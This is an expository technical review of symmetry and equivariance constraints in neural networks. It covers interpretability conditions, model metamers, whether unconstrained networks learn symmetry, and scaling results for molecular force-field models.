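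The compiled version subtracts the activations of the lower-ranked object from those of the higher-ranked one. It then looks for weights that increase the concept's score by 1 along every difference. Suppose a network stores an apple as two numbers, one for diameter and one for redness, and the user says that the apple (3, 3) is larger than the apple (1, 2). The difference is (2, 1), and the formula gives the weights 0.4 and 0.2. The two apples then score 1.8 and 0.8, in the right order. But the larger apple also happened to be redder, so the score for size now depends partly on redness. An apple stored as (1, 8), as small as the second but much redder, scores 2.0 and counts as the largest of the three.

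A second pair may not correct this. If the user also ranks (2, 3) above (1, 3), which differ only in diameter, the weights become 1 for diameter and −1 for redness. Redness now makes an apple seem smaller, because the formula forces the score difference in each pair to equal exactly 1.

The paper says that compiled symmetries hold across all inputs, but its proof for this symmetry covers only the ranked pairs. The proof also assumes that no difference between paired examples is a weighted sum of the others. Three apples of different sizes break this assumption if the designer uses every pair, because the difference between small and large is the sum of the differences between small and medium and between medium and large. The designer can avoid this problem by using only neighbouring pairs, but the result for a new apple still depends on which examples the user ranked.

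### Tests on existing models

The researchers next measured how far existing models violate the constraints. To test the first one, they made a series of increasingly red copies of an image of a handwritten digit. They tested CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2, which all process both images and text. For CLIP, they measured how closely its representation of each image matched its representation of the word "red". They asked the other two models which of two images was redder, three times for each pair, and took the majority answer.

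The three models disagreed with one another in most cases and often got the order wrong. Moondream2 and Qwen2 sometimes changed their answer when the researchers swapped the two images. These failures matter because designers often use such models to label concepts automatically.

The researchers repaired Moondream2's ranking without training the model. They made reference images with known amounts of red, matched each test image to the reference with the most similar activations, and ranked the test images by the amount of red in their matches. The resulting order was perfect, so the information was present inside the model even though its answers did not reflect it. But the repair needed ordered examples of the same kind as the test images, and the experiment covered only one easily controlled concept.

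For the second constraint, the researchers examined chain-of-thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible violation, Qwen2.5 scored above 0.8. They conclude that its predictions are largely independent of what the written reasoning encodes. But the score gives equal weight to every direction in which the output can change, except very weak ones, which the researchers discard. A prediction could therefore depend mainly on the written reasoning and still get a high score because of many minor influences.

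Steerling-8B, the language model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, has about 33,000 concepts that its designers specified and 101,000 that it learned without labels. The researchers considered only the specified concepts, and found that the 500 most active, about 1.5% of them, were enough to bring the violation below 0.1. But 500 concepts are too many for a person to follow. When the researchers kept only 16, the violation was almost zero, but the model's predictions got worse. Because they left out the unlabelled concepts, the result does not show how much the complete model relies on things that nobody has named.

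### What the concepts leave out

The paper describes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as an artefact of model design, but it also proves that a model restricted to its concepts can lose information. The concepts are computed from the input, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than the input does. If they leave out something relevant, a model that satisfies the second symmetry has less information about the answer.

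The proposed solution is a residual path, a second part of the network that receives the full input and corrects the answer of the readable concept part. One of the two rules that protect the concept part is isolation, which requires it to learn from its own errors as if the residual did not exist. Otherwise, the residual might learn to recognise apples by their texture, leaving the concept part with little error to learn from. With isolation, switching off the residual after training leaves exactly the model that the concept part would have become on its own.

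Consistency is the rule that changing a concept by hand must change the full model's output by the same amount as it changes the concept part's output. For example, suppose the concept part contributes 0.8 to the score for "apple" and the residual contributes 1.5, for a total of 2.3. If setting "round" to zero lowers the concept part's contribution to 0.3, the total must fall to 1.8.

The researchers tested the idea with five small language models, trained on simple stories with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. One was an ordinary model, and the other four used 623 concepts. The researchers compared the models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model that used only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of the ordinary one. Adding a residual closed most of the gap.

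The abstract goes further and claims that language models designed this way match ordinary ones "without making any compromise on interpretability". The comparison was not quite equal, because the model with an isolated residual stored 6.0 million numbers and the ordinary one stored 4.2 million. An automatic procedure also extracted the concepts, although the experiment with red digits had shown that automatic labels can be unreliable.

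A more basic problem is that the complete model no longer satisfies the second symmetry, because two apples with the same size and roundness but different textures can get different outputs. Only the concept part satisfies that symmetry. In these experiments, the concept part alone predicted text poorly, so much of the complete model's ability to predict text must have come from the residual.

The experiments therefore support a narrower claim, that a designer can add a readable part to a network without losing much accuracy. This is useful because people can change a concept and predict part of the effect. But a trade-off remains, because the concepts explain less of the answer as the residual part contributes more.

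### Structure that people have no words for

In February 2026, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues raised two objections to the four-condition version in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They regard symmetries as a useful complement to their own approach of asking what the available evidence can establish about a network's internal variables, but they deny that symmetries are enough to define interpretability.

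Their first objection is that the framework does not explain how violating a symmetry leads to a concrete failure of an existing interpretability method. *The Standard Interpretable Model* partly answers this objection, although it does not cite their paper. In the test with red digits, violating the first symmetry means that an automatic labelling method ranks images inconsistently, which is a concrete failure. But for the chain-of-thought test, nobody has shown that a score of 0.8 rather than 0.4 makes users' predictions worse or a correction to the model less likely to work.

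The second objection is that choosing symmetries for people's convenience risks a streetlight effect, in which researchers look only where looking is easy. A network may depend on structure that does not respect these symmetries, and researchers could miss it. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a network may contain distinctions that people have no words for and can find only with the right kind of experiment.

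Neither objection seems to have received a direct reply. The January paper does discuss whether its list of symmetries might be incomplete, and says that researchers can add new ones. That would help if the list omitted some property that people want from explanations, but not with noticing unfamiliar structure in a network, because the conditions start from concepts the user already has.

A model restricted to familiar concepts cannot use unfamiliar structure, so its accuracy suffers. Adding a residual path lets the model use this structure, but its designers still have no explanation of it. They can at least measure how often the residual changes the answer to estimate how much remains unexplained.

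### Symmetries or commuting conditions?

*The Standard Interpretable Model* defines a symmetry as a group action, but most of this programme's conditions do not fit that definition.

Like ordinary equivariance, inference equivariance requires two routes through a diagram to give the same result, but it does not require a group of transformations. In ordinary equivariance, f(gx) = g f(x), the same network f appears on both sides, and g is a transformation, such as a quarter-turn, that one can repeat or reverse. In inference equivariance, h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)), the model m appears on one side and a person h on the other. The translation τ goes from the model's vocabulary to the user's, so applying it twice makes no sense, and Barbiero and colleagues note that it does not need to be reversible. They adapted the condition from research on causal abstraction, which studies when a simple causal model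 correctly summarises a detailed one.

The first condition of *The Standard Interpretable Model* comes closer, but its set of transformations is not a group either. Two enlargements in a row make another enlargement, but the set contains only transformations that raise the user's score. It has no inverses, because undoing an enlargement shrinks the apple and lowers the score, and no "do nothing" element, because doing nothing leaves the score unchanged. For size, a designer could add these and require the model's score to fall when the apple shrinks and stay the same when nothing is done. That would be harder for "round", because nobody has a rule for the transformations.

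The second condition can be a group symmetry. The reversible transformations of the input that leave every concept score unchanged form a group, and the orbit of an apple under this group is the set of all inputs with the same scores as the apple. A model is invariant under the group exactly when it gives one answer for each combination of scores. But this only restates the premise that the output depends on the concepts alone. Unlike the group of rotations, which is known before anyone chooses a concept, this group depends on the concepts, which come from data.

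Whether the third condition involves a group depends on the user. Reversing the sign of a concept's score involves one because doing it twice restores the original, but averaging does not because it can erase information. For a wave, there is a distance at which the values on either side of any point cancel, so their average is zero everywhere. Averaging a function that is already zero gives the same result, so nobody could tell which function produced it.

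The difference matters because the most powerful tools for symmetric networks depend on groups. Schur's lemma and weight sharing reduced the layer on the ring from 16 free weights to four, but a commuting condition between a model and a user allows no comparable calculation. Joshi and colleagues also seem to have read the proposal as concerning transformations that preserve the meaning of an explanation, which is closer to Crabbé and van der Schaar's tests than to any of the four conditions.

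Interpretability can borrow only the procedure from symmetry constraints, which is to write a requirement as an equation and then turn it into a penalty or an architecture. *The Standard Interpretable Model* first illustrates this with a model whose output must not depend on the order of its inputs, which is a true group symmetry. A model that applies the same function to each input and adds up the results meets this requirement whatever the inputs are. The designer can guarantee this because all the reorderings are known in advance, unlike a user's idea of "round".

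## Do the built-in equivalences match the ones people use?

The case for symmetry constraints rests on equivalences that people already understand, which can mean either that they understand the transformation or that they treat the original and the result as the same. People understand what turning an image upside down does to it, but whether they treat the two versions as the same depends on what the image shows and why they are looking at it. A network may also treat many other inputs as the same, including some that no person would group together.

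### A 6 and a 9

A half-turn changes a 6 into a 9, so a network whose output is invariant to half-turns must give both images the same label and cannot tell them apart. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call this constraint incorrect for a 6 and correct for a 0, which keeps its label when turned. They call it extrinsic for a 4, because an upside-down 4 resembles nothing in the data and the constraint therefore contradicts no label. Earlier work had found that extrinsic constraints can help, but Wang and colleagues proved that they can also do harm.

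They also calculated the minimum error that an incorrect constraint causes. An invariant network gives every image in an orbit the same label, so it does best by choosing the most common correct label in each orbit. Suppose that 12% of all images are 6s and 8% are 9s, with the same ratio in every orbit that contains them. The network should then label them all as 6s, which gets 8% of all images wrong however much training data it has.

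Equivariant inner layers can preserve the distinction between a 6 and a 9. The activations for the 9 are those for the 6 multiplied by a known matrix, and a final step that is not invariant can tell them apart. *RECON* (2025) instead estimates the usual orientations of 6s and 9s separately and uses them to distinguish the digits.

A researcher examining the invariant network might find a feature for "6 or 9". People don't use this concept when they read a phone number, but they do when they sort plastic fridge magnets, because one piece can serve as either digit. The half-turn that makes a 6 into a 9 is equally easy to understand in both cases.

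### Small steps that add up

Most people read a 6 tilted by ten degrees as a 6, but read one turned upside down as a 9. A network that is exactly invariant to ten-degree turns gives the same output for both, because a group that contains a ten-degree turn also contains any number of them in a row, and 18 of them make a half-turn.

Romero and Lohit (2021), in *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data*, built networks that are equivariant only to some rotations, such as those between −90 and 90 degrees. This range is not a group, because two turns of 60 degrees make 120, so the equivariance generally holds only approximately. Each layer learns its own range from the training data, which is useful because the edges in a photograph of a face can point in any direction, while the face itself is usually close to upright. These networks matched fully equivariant ones on randomly rotated digits and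 did better at telling 6s from 9s and at classifying natural images. Their equivalences are closer to the ones people use, but the designer no longer sets the range or has an exact guarantee of equivariance.

Small changes in meaning can also add up across paraphrases. "Slim" can often replace "thin", "thin" can replace "skinny", and "skinny" can replace "scrawny", but unlike "slim", "scrawny" is insulting. A network that was exactly invariant to each replacement would have to treat "slim" and "scrawny" as the same.

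Changes of lighting pose a different problem because they are not always reversible. If we dim the four-pixel image 9 2 / 1 3 by subtracting 3 from each pixel and setting any negative values to zero, we get 6 0 / 0 0. Dimming 9 3 / 1 3 in the same way gives the same result, so we can't recover the original from the dimmed image.

Swapping two names throughout a text forms a group, because doing it twice restores the text. But whether the swap matters depends on the context. An invented story about Alice usually works just as well if she is called Carol, while "Marie Curie discovered radium" becomes false if Carol replaces Curie.

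### Images that only a network finds alike

A network can also be invariant to far more than its designer intended. The total brightness of a four-pixel image stays the same under quarter-turns, as it should. But the images 9 2 / 1 3 and 4 4 / 4 3 also have the same total, 15, although no rotation turns one into the other.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, call such inputs model metamers. In research on human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. To make a model metamer, the researchers recorded the activations that a photograph produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activations. Because every later stage depends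 only on that one, the network also gave both images the same label.

If people shared the network's invariances, they would recognise the metamer as the same kind of object. Feather and colleagues tested this with ten image classifiers, in two experiments where 22 and 21 participants sorted the images into 16 categories. Metamers from the early stages of most networks closely resembled the original photographs and were easy to recognise. At later stages recognition declined for all ten networks, falling close to chance (about 6%) at the last stages. Many of these images looked like noise. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results, with late-stage metamers that sounded like noise.

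Most of the invariances that people lacked seemed to be specific to a single network. Other networks also generally failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers, and the metamers that they recognised more often were also easier for people. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) therefore made images that matched the activations of several networks at once. Even the late-stage metamers were recognisable when made with four convolutional networks, but not when made with four vision transformers or any single network. However, the study tested recognisability on other networks, not on people.

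An earlier experiment showed how little of an image a classifier's answer can depend on. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built an image classifier that can run backwards because its last layer retains all the information in the image. A thousand of the numbers in that layer are the scores for the thousand possible classes, and the rest do not affect its answer. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first. The classifier was about as accurate as ordinary ones of the time, and a similar attack also worked on an ordinary network.

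Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards predicting the right label but not using all the evidence for it. In one test, they added a single pixel to each training digit, with its position indicating the label. A standard network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 74% of new digits without the pixel. In an invertible network, whose input can be recovered from its output, a modified loss reduced the error on such digits from 57% to 35%.

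### Training that narrows the gap

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, tested whether the way a network is trained affects how many of its invariances people share. Like Feather and colleagues, they turned noise into an image that the network represented almost the same way as a target photograph. They then asked people whether this image looked more like the target or the original noise. Each survey used 100 images and three participants.

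Some of the networks were trained adversarially, meaning on images with small changes chosen to fool the network. The table shows how often people chose the target, for networks trained on ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0% | 93.2% |
| ResNet50 | 5.3% | 99.5% |
| VGG16 | 0% | 95.5% |

The improvement is very large, but the question was easy, because an image can be closer to a photograph than to noise and still be hard to recognise. Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object and also found that adversarial training helped, but the late-stage metamers remained harder to recognise than natural images. The benefit also depends on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained VGG16 scored only 38.8%, compared with 96% for a ResNet18.

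The score also depends on how the images are searched for. Nanda and colleagues repeated the comparison with an automatic measure of visual similarity, and the adversarially trained ResNet50 scored 51%. Its score fell to 14% when they searched for images that looked different from the target. When they favoured images with natural-looking features, the standard ResNet50's score rose from 0% to 16%. Researchers often use similar restrictions to visualise what a network's features detect, and Feather and colleagues warn that these restrictions can hide how much the features differ from human perception.

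Adversarial training can also introduce a wrong equivalence. It trains a network to ignore all changes below a certain size, but some small changes alter what an image shows. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained this way were more likely than ordinary ones to keep the same prediction when a small change had altered the correct label. This is consistent with the results on metamers, since a network can lose invariances to noise-like patterns and still gain an unwanted invariance to small, meaningful changes.

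### One constraint leaves the other invariances in place

A symmetry constraint relates only the activations of images in the same orbit, so it cannot rule out metamers from different orbits. If an equivariant layer f gives two images x and y the same activations, then f(gx) = g f(x) = g f(y) = f(gy) for any rotation g in the group, so the images remain metamers when both are rotated by g. This makes metamers easier for researchers to find, because each pair they discover also gives them its rotated versions.

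Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, give a way to count the unwanted invariances around a particular input. If the input consists of d numbers and the activations respond to small changes in r independent directions, then d − r directions of change have almost no effect. For the four-pixel image, d is 4 and the total brightness responds in only one direction, so three directions remain. For example, raising one pixel slightly and lowering its neighbour by the same amount does not change the total. None of these small changes is a quarter-turn, so the built-in symmetry does not account for them.

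Xu and colleagues then looked for metamers in graph neural networks, which process items connected by links, such as research papers that cite one another. These networks have a built-in symmetry, since renumbering the items only reorders their activations. They kept the links and searched for new descriptions of the items that produced nearly the same first-layer activations as the originals. For one standard network and the Cora collection of papers, the new descriptions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the originals, yet 96% of the papers kept the same predicted label. Across six networks and five datasets, the similarity ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, and 82% to 99.9% of labels stayed the same.

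Xu and colleagues consider this much invariance excessive, but they did not ask people to judge the descriptions. Two lists of words can differ greatly and still describe papers on the same subject. The researchers also failed to find metamers by changing the links. About 20% of the labels changed even when the links remained very similar.

Experiments on images also suggest that adding known invariances doesn't remove the unknown ones. Nanda and colleagues trained ordinary networks on images they had flipped, blurred, turned grey or changed in colour. This did not improve the networks' scores on the automatic measure of visual similarity, which they used here in place of people's judgements. Feather and colleagues tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving different versions of an image similar activations. People were also worse at recognising metamers from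 these networks' later stages, and did little better than chance on those from the last stages. All of these invariances were soft constraints, and nobody seems to have shown people metamers from an image classifier with built-in rotation symmetry.

A constraint can solve the problem if it covers everything irrelevant to the task. Jacobsen and colleagues placed points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10, and trained a network to classify which sphere a point was on. Its accuracy was 100%, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's output. A rotation-invariant network that classified one point on each sphere correctly would classify all of them correctly, because its output would depend only on the distance from the centre. But nobody knows a group of transformations that covers every irrelevant difference between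 photographs.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments used image classifiers that are much smaller than current models. Making metamers also requires access to a network's activations, so outside researchers cannot repeat the test on closed models. They can still compare the models' answers with people's judgements.

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) found the opposite mismatch, in which models lacked an invariance that people have. They showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. The table gives the percentage of rotated pairs that two closed models recognised. They rotated the letters and characters by 10 to 90 degrees, and the photographs and sketches by 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

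| Images | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Printed English letters | 53% | 79% |
| Handwritten English letters | 39% | 37% |
| Handwritten characters from 50 scripts | 70% | 55% |
| Photographs | 99% | 85% |
| Sketches of objects | 85% | 73% |

Four open Qwen models did much worse, recognising at most 32% of the rotated letters and characters. When the images showed different characters, all the models usually answered correctly, mainly because they tended to answer "no". Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising familiar objects rather than comparing shapes. Newer models may do better.

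These answers do not show how the models represent rotation internally. Qiu and colleagues also tested four image encoders, the parts that turn images into activations. The activations of an image and its rotated copy became less similar as the angle increased, but this can also happen in an equivariant network.

Current large multimodal models also commonly miss visual differences, according to *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025), which used more than 489,000 images to measure the smallest change to an image that a model can detect. The models are relatively good at detecting blur, noise and watermarks, though.

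### Names, translations and moral rules

Some people hope to extend equivariance from images to moral and legal principles. Two forum posts on "alignment from equivariance" describe a language model that receives a story about an embezzler and recommends what to do. If the embezzler's name changes, only the name in the recommendation should change. Such a rule could also make training more efficient. A model that had learned that it is wrong to kill someone and then eat a sandwich would not need another example with a burrito.

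The author calls the proposal to build a moral principle into a network a speculative research direction, offers no mechanism for doing it, and says it is not interpretability. The author also doubts that names are always irrelevant. The law on embezzlement may be the same for everyone, but an assault victim's name could be a reason to ask different questions, such as whether the assault was a hate crime.

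For a simple name swap, a designer can guarantee that a model's output stays the same without changing the network. Suppose a model recommends calling the police with probability 0.6 when the story is about Alice and 0.4 when it is about Bob. The designer can run both versions and average the results, which gives 0.5 for either name. However, the network still processes the two stories differently, so its activations are no easier to interpret.

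Paraphrases are harder because nobody can list them all. *Alignment from equivariance II* describes an objection by Philip Kreer and Nicky Case that a slight change of wording may give a sentence a completely different internal representation. In response, the post proposes a test that needs only the model's answers. A researcher asks the model in English whether it should do something, has it translate the question into German, and checks whether it gives the same answer in both languages. For longer answers, the model also judges whether each is a reasonable translation of the other.

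The author did not run this test, and passing it would prove little. A model that answered yes to every question would pass, just as a network that outputs zero for every image is invariant. The model also does its own translating, so it could mistranslate a question in a way that preserves its answer. Nor does the test help anyone read the activations, which the post calls "unreadable vectors". A reader of the post suggested applying the idea to a model's internal features, but thought it would be hard to decide which quantities to compare. *Moral gauge theory*, another forum post on symmetry and morality, also describes itself as speculative.

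*Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) studies models that process text, images and audio in one shared network. It compares the activations for the different kinds of input at each layer to investigate why a model's answers can depend on the form of the input. This method diagnoses inconsistency in existing models but does not impose a constraint to prevent it. No study seems to have tested whether enforcing consistency under paraphrase, translation or name swaps makes a language model's representations easier to read.

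## Would an unconstrained network learn the same structure anyway?

Olah and colleagues found rotated curve detectors in InceptionV1, which had no rotation constraint. If ordinary training usually produced such structure, building it in would do little more than guarantee it. Whether ordinary training does so depends on how symmetric a trained network's outputs become, and on whether symmetric outputs imply symmetric layers.

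### From symmetric outputs to symmetric layers

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, proved that under certain conditions, if a whole network is exactly equivariant, every layer is equivariant too, under some rule for how the hidden activations change when the input is transformed. Under those conditions, a network cannot give symmetric answers through asymmetric layers whose irregularities cancel each other.

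The main condition is that the weights are identifiable, meaning that the network's input-output function determines them, apart from changes that cancel between layers. For example, in a network that adds the outputs of two hidden neurons, tanh(2x₁ + x₂) and tanh(x₁ + 2x₂), swapping the two neurons changes the weights but not the function. Reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron also leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

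The same network illustrates the proof. Swapping x₁ and x₂ does not change the output. Exchanging the two weights inside each neuron has the same effect as swapping the inputs, and gives tanh(x₁ + 2x₂) and tanh(2x₁ + x₂). The new weights compute the same function as the old ones, so by identifiability they can differ only by a rearrangement of the hidden layer. In this case, the two neurons are swapped. Swapping the inputs therefore has the same effect on the hidden layer as swapping the neurons, which makes the layer equivariant. The general proof repeats this argument for every transformation. Identifiability allows only one rearrangement for each, so the rearrangements combine in the same way as the transformations.

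The theorem has to make an exception for neurons that don't affect the output. Shahverdi and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to 2x₁ + 3x₂ but has an outgoing weight of zero. This neuron makes the hidden layer asymmetric, although setting its incoming weights to zero would restore the symmetry without changing the function. A researcher reading the original weights would still find an asymmetric neuron.

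Mathematicians have proved the required identifiability for tanh and a few other nonlinear functions, but not for deep networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. One obstacle is that ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so a pair of neurons can pass a value through unchanged. Identifiability is also unproven for deep networks with standard attention, and the theorem does not cover skip connections, which let a value bypass a layer. Most current networks have at least one of these features.

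The theorem also requires exact symmetry, and it doesn't limit how asymmetric the layers can be when the outputs are only approximately symmetric. This matters most for rotations by any angle. In a tanh network, hidden neurons can only swap places or change sign, and neither can happen gradually as an object turns, so each neuron that affects the output would have to stay constant. But a weighted sum of raw coordinates is constant under every rotation only if all its weights are zero. A plain tanh network therefore cannot learn exact rotation symmetry from raw coordinates unless it ignores them.

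Shahverdi and colleagues also examined small networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and their mirror images. With tanh, the first layer relied on symmetric filters and on pairs of mirrored filters, some with the sign reversed, as the theorem predicts. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, a network trained to reproduce its input had many pairs of filters that were negatives of each other, which let values bypass the nonlinearity. In a network with an attention layer, mirroring the image swapped two of the eight attention heads. The researchers added a penalty for asymmetry halfway through training, so these examples show what a learned symmetry can look like, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

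### How quickly training produces symmetry

In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a molecular model's error comes from imperfect symmetry. They rotated a molecule, ran the model and rotated its output back. A perfectly equivariant model gives the same result for every rotation. Other models' results vary, but their average over all rotations is exactly equivariant.

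When the loss is the squared error, it splits into the squared error of the average prediction across orientations and the variance around that average. Suppose the correct value is 10, and two orientations give 7 and 9 after the outputs are rotated back. The squared errors are 9 and 1, so the loss is their mean, 5. The average prediction is 8, which has a squared error of 4. Each prediction is 1 away from that average, so the variance is 1. Imperfect symmetry therefore accounts for 20% of the loss.

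The researchers applied this measure to three models trained on randomly rotated examples. In all three, the share of the loss on held-out data fell to about 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, which took minutes.

| Model | Task | Share after the early fall | Share later in training | Hidden activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EScAIP | Forces on atoms | 0.1% | 0.006% at the end | Invariant by design |
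| Proteína | Generating protein backbones | 2% or less | Up to 6%, depending on the noise level | Last layer approximately equivariant |
| VoxMol | Removing noise from molecules on a 3D grid | 2% | 5–10% | Neither invariant nor equivariant in tests |

The early fall hardly depended on the size of the model or the training set. With EScAIP it happened a quarter of the way through the first pass over 950,000 examples, and also with only 500 examples. Shen and colleagues attribute the speed to the shape of the loss. The part due to asymmetry curves more evenly in different directions than the rest, so training reduces it more easily. The share rose again in Proteína and VoxMol. In VoxMol this was because other errors kept shrinking while the asymmetry levelled off.

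EScAIP is weak evidence that unconstrained networks learn symmetry, because only its last step can break the symmetry. VoxMol is a better test. Its outputs were nearly equivariant, but its hidden activations, the most important result for interpretability, did not simply rotate with the molecule. The activations for a rotated molecule had a median cosine similarity of 0.6 with a rotated copy of the original molecule's activations, about the same as the similarity between different molecules.

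VoxMol's feature maps may follow a less obvious rule than rotating with the input. In a group convolution, for example, the maps both rotate and change places when the input rotates, so a test that only rotated them would miss the symmetry. Researchers studying VoxMol have to guess the rule because the symmetry isn't built in.

In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of the total squared size of each layer's activations belongs to each type of irreducible representation. For the four-pixel image, the squares of 9, 2, 3 and 1 add up to 95. The sum of the pixels accounts for 15²/4 = 56.25 of this, so 59% of the total stays fixed under rotation and the rest belongs to the alternating sum and the pair. This method describes how a layer depends on orientation without assuming a rule, but it does not identify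 which activations belong together.

They studied PET, a transformer that learns rotation symmetry from rotated examples and predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. The median ratio of the symmetry error to the total error was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress. These ratios use errors rather than squared errors. Squaring them gives 1%, 10% and 7%, which can be roughly compared with Shen and colleagues' shares.

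PET learned its symmetries at different times. For about the first 20 passes through the data, its outputs, including those meant to be forces, behaved mostly like numbers that rotation leaves unchanged. The force outputs then suddenly began to rotate like arrows. One component of the stress, which follows a more complicated rule, appeared only around pass 200. A researcher who examined the network early in training would have found a different symmetry from the one it ended with.

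### Equal data and equal computation

Even if a network can learn a symmetry, building it in might save data or computation. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how simulated solid objects move and collide. They compared a standard transformer with one that was equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts but otherwise similar in design.

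When training data were scarce, the equivariant transformer did much better than the standard one. Training the standard transformer on transformed copies of the data closed this gap, provided that it made thousands of passes. With practically unlimited data and equal computation, the equivariant model's loss was still about half the standard model's. This advantage stayed roughly constant as computation increased a thousandfold, to 10¹⁹ operations.

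However, Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations rather than training time. Two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the software for the equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently. According to the scaling law they fitted, the standard transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss, so most of the equivariant model's advantage would disappear if it ran ten times slower. They also point out that they tested only one task and one pair of architectures.

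In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a larger advantage in predicting molecular energies and forces. In their experiments, the error fell as a power of the computation, with an exponent that depended on the architecture. The last column of the table shows the effect of ten times as much computation under each exponent.

| Network | How it handles rotation | Exponent | Fall in error |
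|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | No constraint | 0.14 | 28% |
| EGNN | Fixed numbers and arrows | 0.17 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Invariant distances and angles | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | Several types of irreducible representation | 0.40 | 60% |

The ranking was the same for training time, so slower operations did not cancel the benefit. Adding a symmetry penalty to the basic network did not improve its exponent, and averaging its predictions over several rotations lowered the error by at most a constant factor.

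These networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC and eSEN process geometry in richer ways than the basic network, and eSEN, which was already equivariant, improved further with more complicated types of irreducible representation. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better geometric features. The largest models also had to fit on a single GPU with 40 GB of memory.

Results from a much larger PET model suggest that the basic network was a weak representative of unconstrained models. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained a version with 730 million parameters. On a test of finding stable materials, its F1 score was 0.924, against 0.925 for the equivariant model eSEN and 0.906 for NequIP, which is also equivariant. On a collection of small molecules, a smaller PET model predicted energies more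 accurately than eSEN in all seven categories and predicted forces more accurately in five.

Rotation symmetry is thus not necessary for high accuracy in this field, though neither comparison isolates its effect. PET needed more passes through the data than the equivariant models, and for the materials test the researchers averaged its predictions over a grid of rotations, which restored much of the missing symmetry at the output.

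### Getting stuck during training

Constraints can also make a network harder to train. Xie and Smidt studied this in small two-layer networks that are equivariant to reordering their inputs. With three inputs and three hidden neurons, each neuron gives one weight, a, to its own input and another weight, b, to each of the other two. The layer therefore has two free weights instead of nine.

When a = b, all three neurons are identical and receive identical updates, so they stay identical. If the weights are suitably scaled, training in small steps cannot cross from the region where a > b to the region where a < b. If training starts in one region and the best solution lies in the other, training can settle at a spurious minimum, a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best possible. Changing the scale of the weights moves the boundary but does not remove it.

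Xie and Smidt showed this with a teacher network that had known weights and a student network of the same form. The constrained student got stuck when it began from a bad starting point. When they removed the constraint and continued training, it escaped and reached a perfect solution. Its symmetry error rose during this training and then returned to zero.

However, it ended with a different symmetry. Suppose the teacher's neurons have weights (3, 1, 1), (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3), so that swapping the first and third inputs swaps the first and third neurons. If the student learns the same neurons in the order (1, 3, 1), (3, 1, 1), (1, 1, 3), that swap exchanges its second and third neurons instead. The outputs are the same, but the hidden layer has a different group representation from the one the designer chose. A researcher who relied on the original design would pair the wrong neurons, and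 would have to work out the new pairing from the weights or examples.

Xie and Smidt found that removing the constraint helps only sometimes, and they do not know exactly when. They proved their results for networks in which the group permutes the hidden neurons. It is unclear how far the results apply to architectures that multiply activations together, as many molecular models do.

### Which models keep the constraint

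Some current scientific models build in symmetry, and others learn it. Hänseroth and Dreßler tested 64 trained models of the forces between atoms in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026). The MACE, GRACE, NequIP, Allegro and SevenNet families build in rotation symmetry, while PET, Orb and AllScAIP learn it. Domina and colleagues cite AlphaFold 3, a 2024 model of protein structure that dropped the strict equivariance of earlier versions.

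Developers who drop the constraint mainly want speed and flexibility. Equivariant operations are often more complicated and use current hardware less efficiently, and Shen and colleagues cite cases in which these operations made models 10 to 100 times slower. The arguments for keeping the constraint are that the symmetry is exact, the network needs less data, and, according to Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, it scales better.

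Even models called unconstrained keep some symmetries. Bigi and colleagues estimated how many transformed copies of an example a network would need to learn each symmetry.

| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Mirror image | 2 |
| Rotation of an atom's surroundings | About 20,000 |
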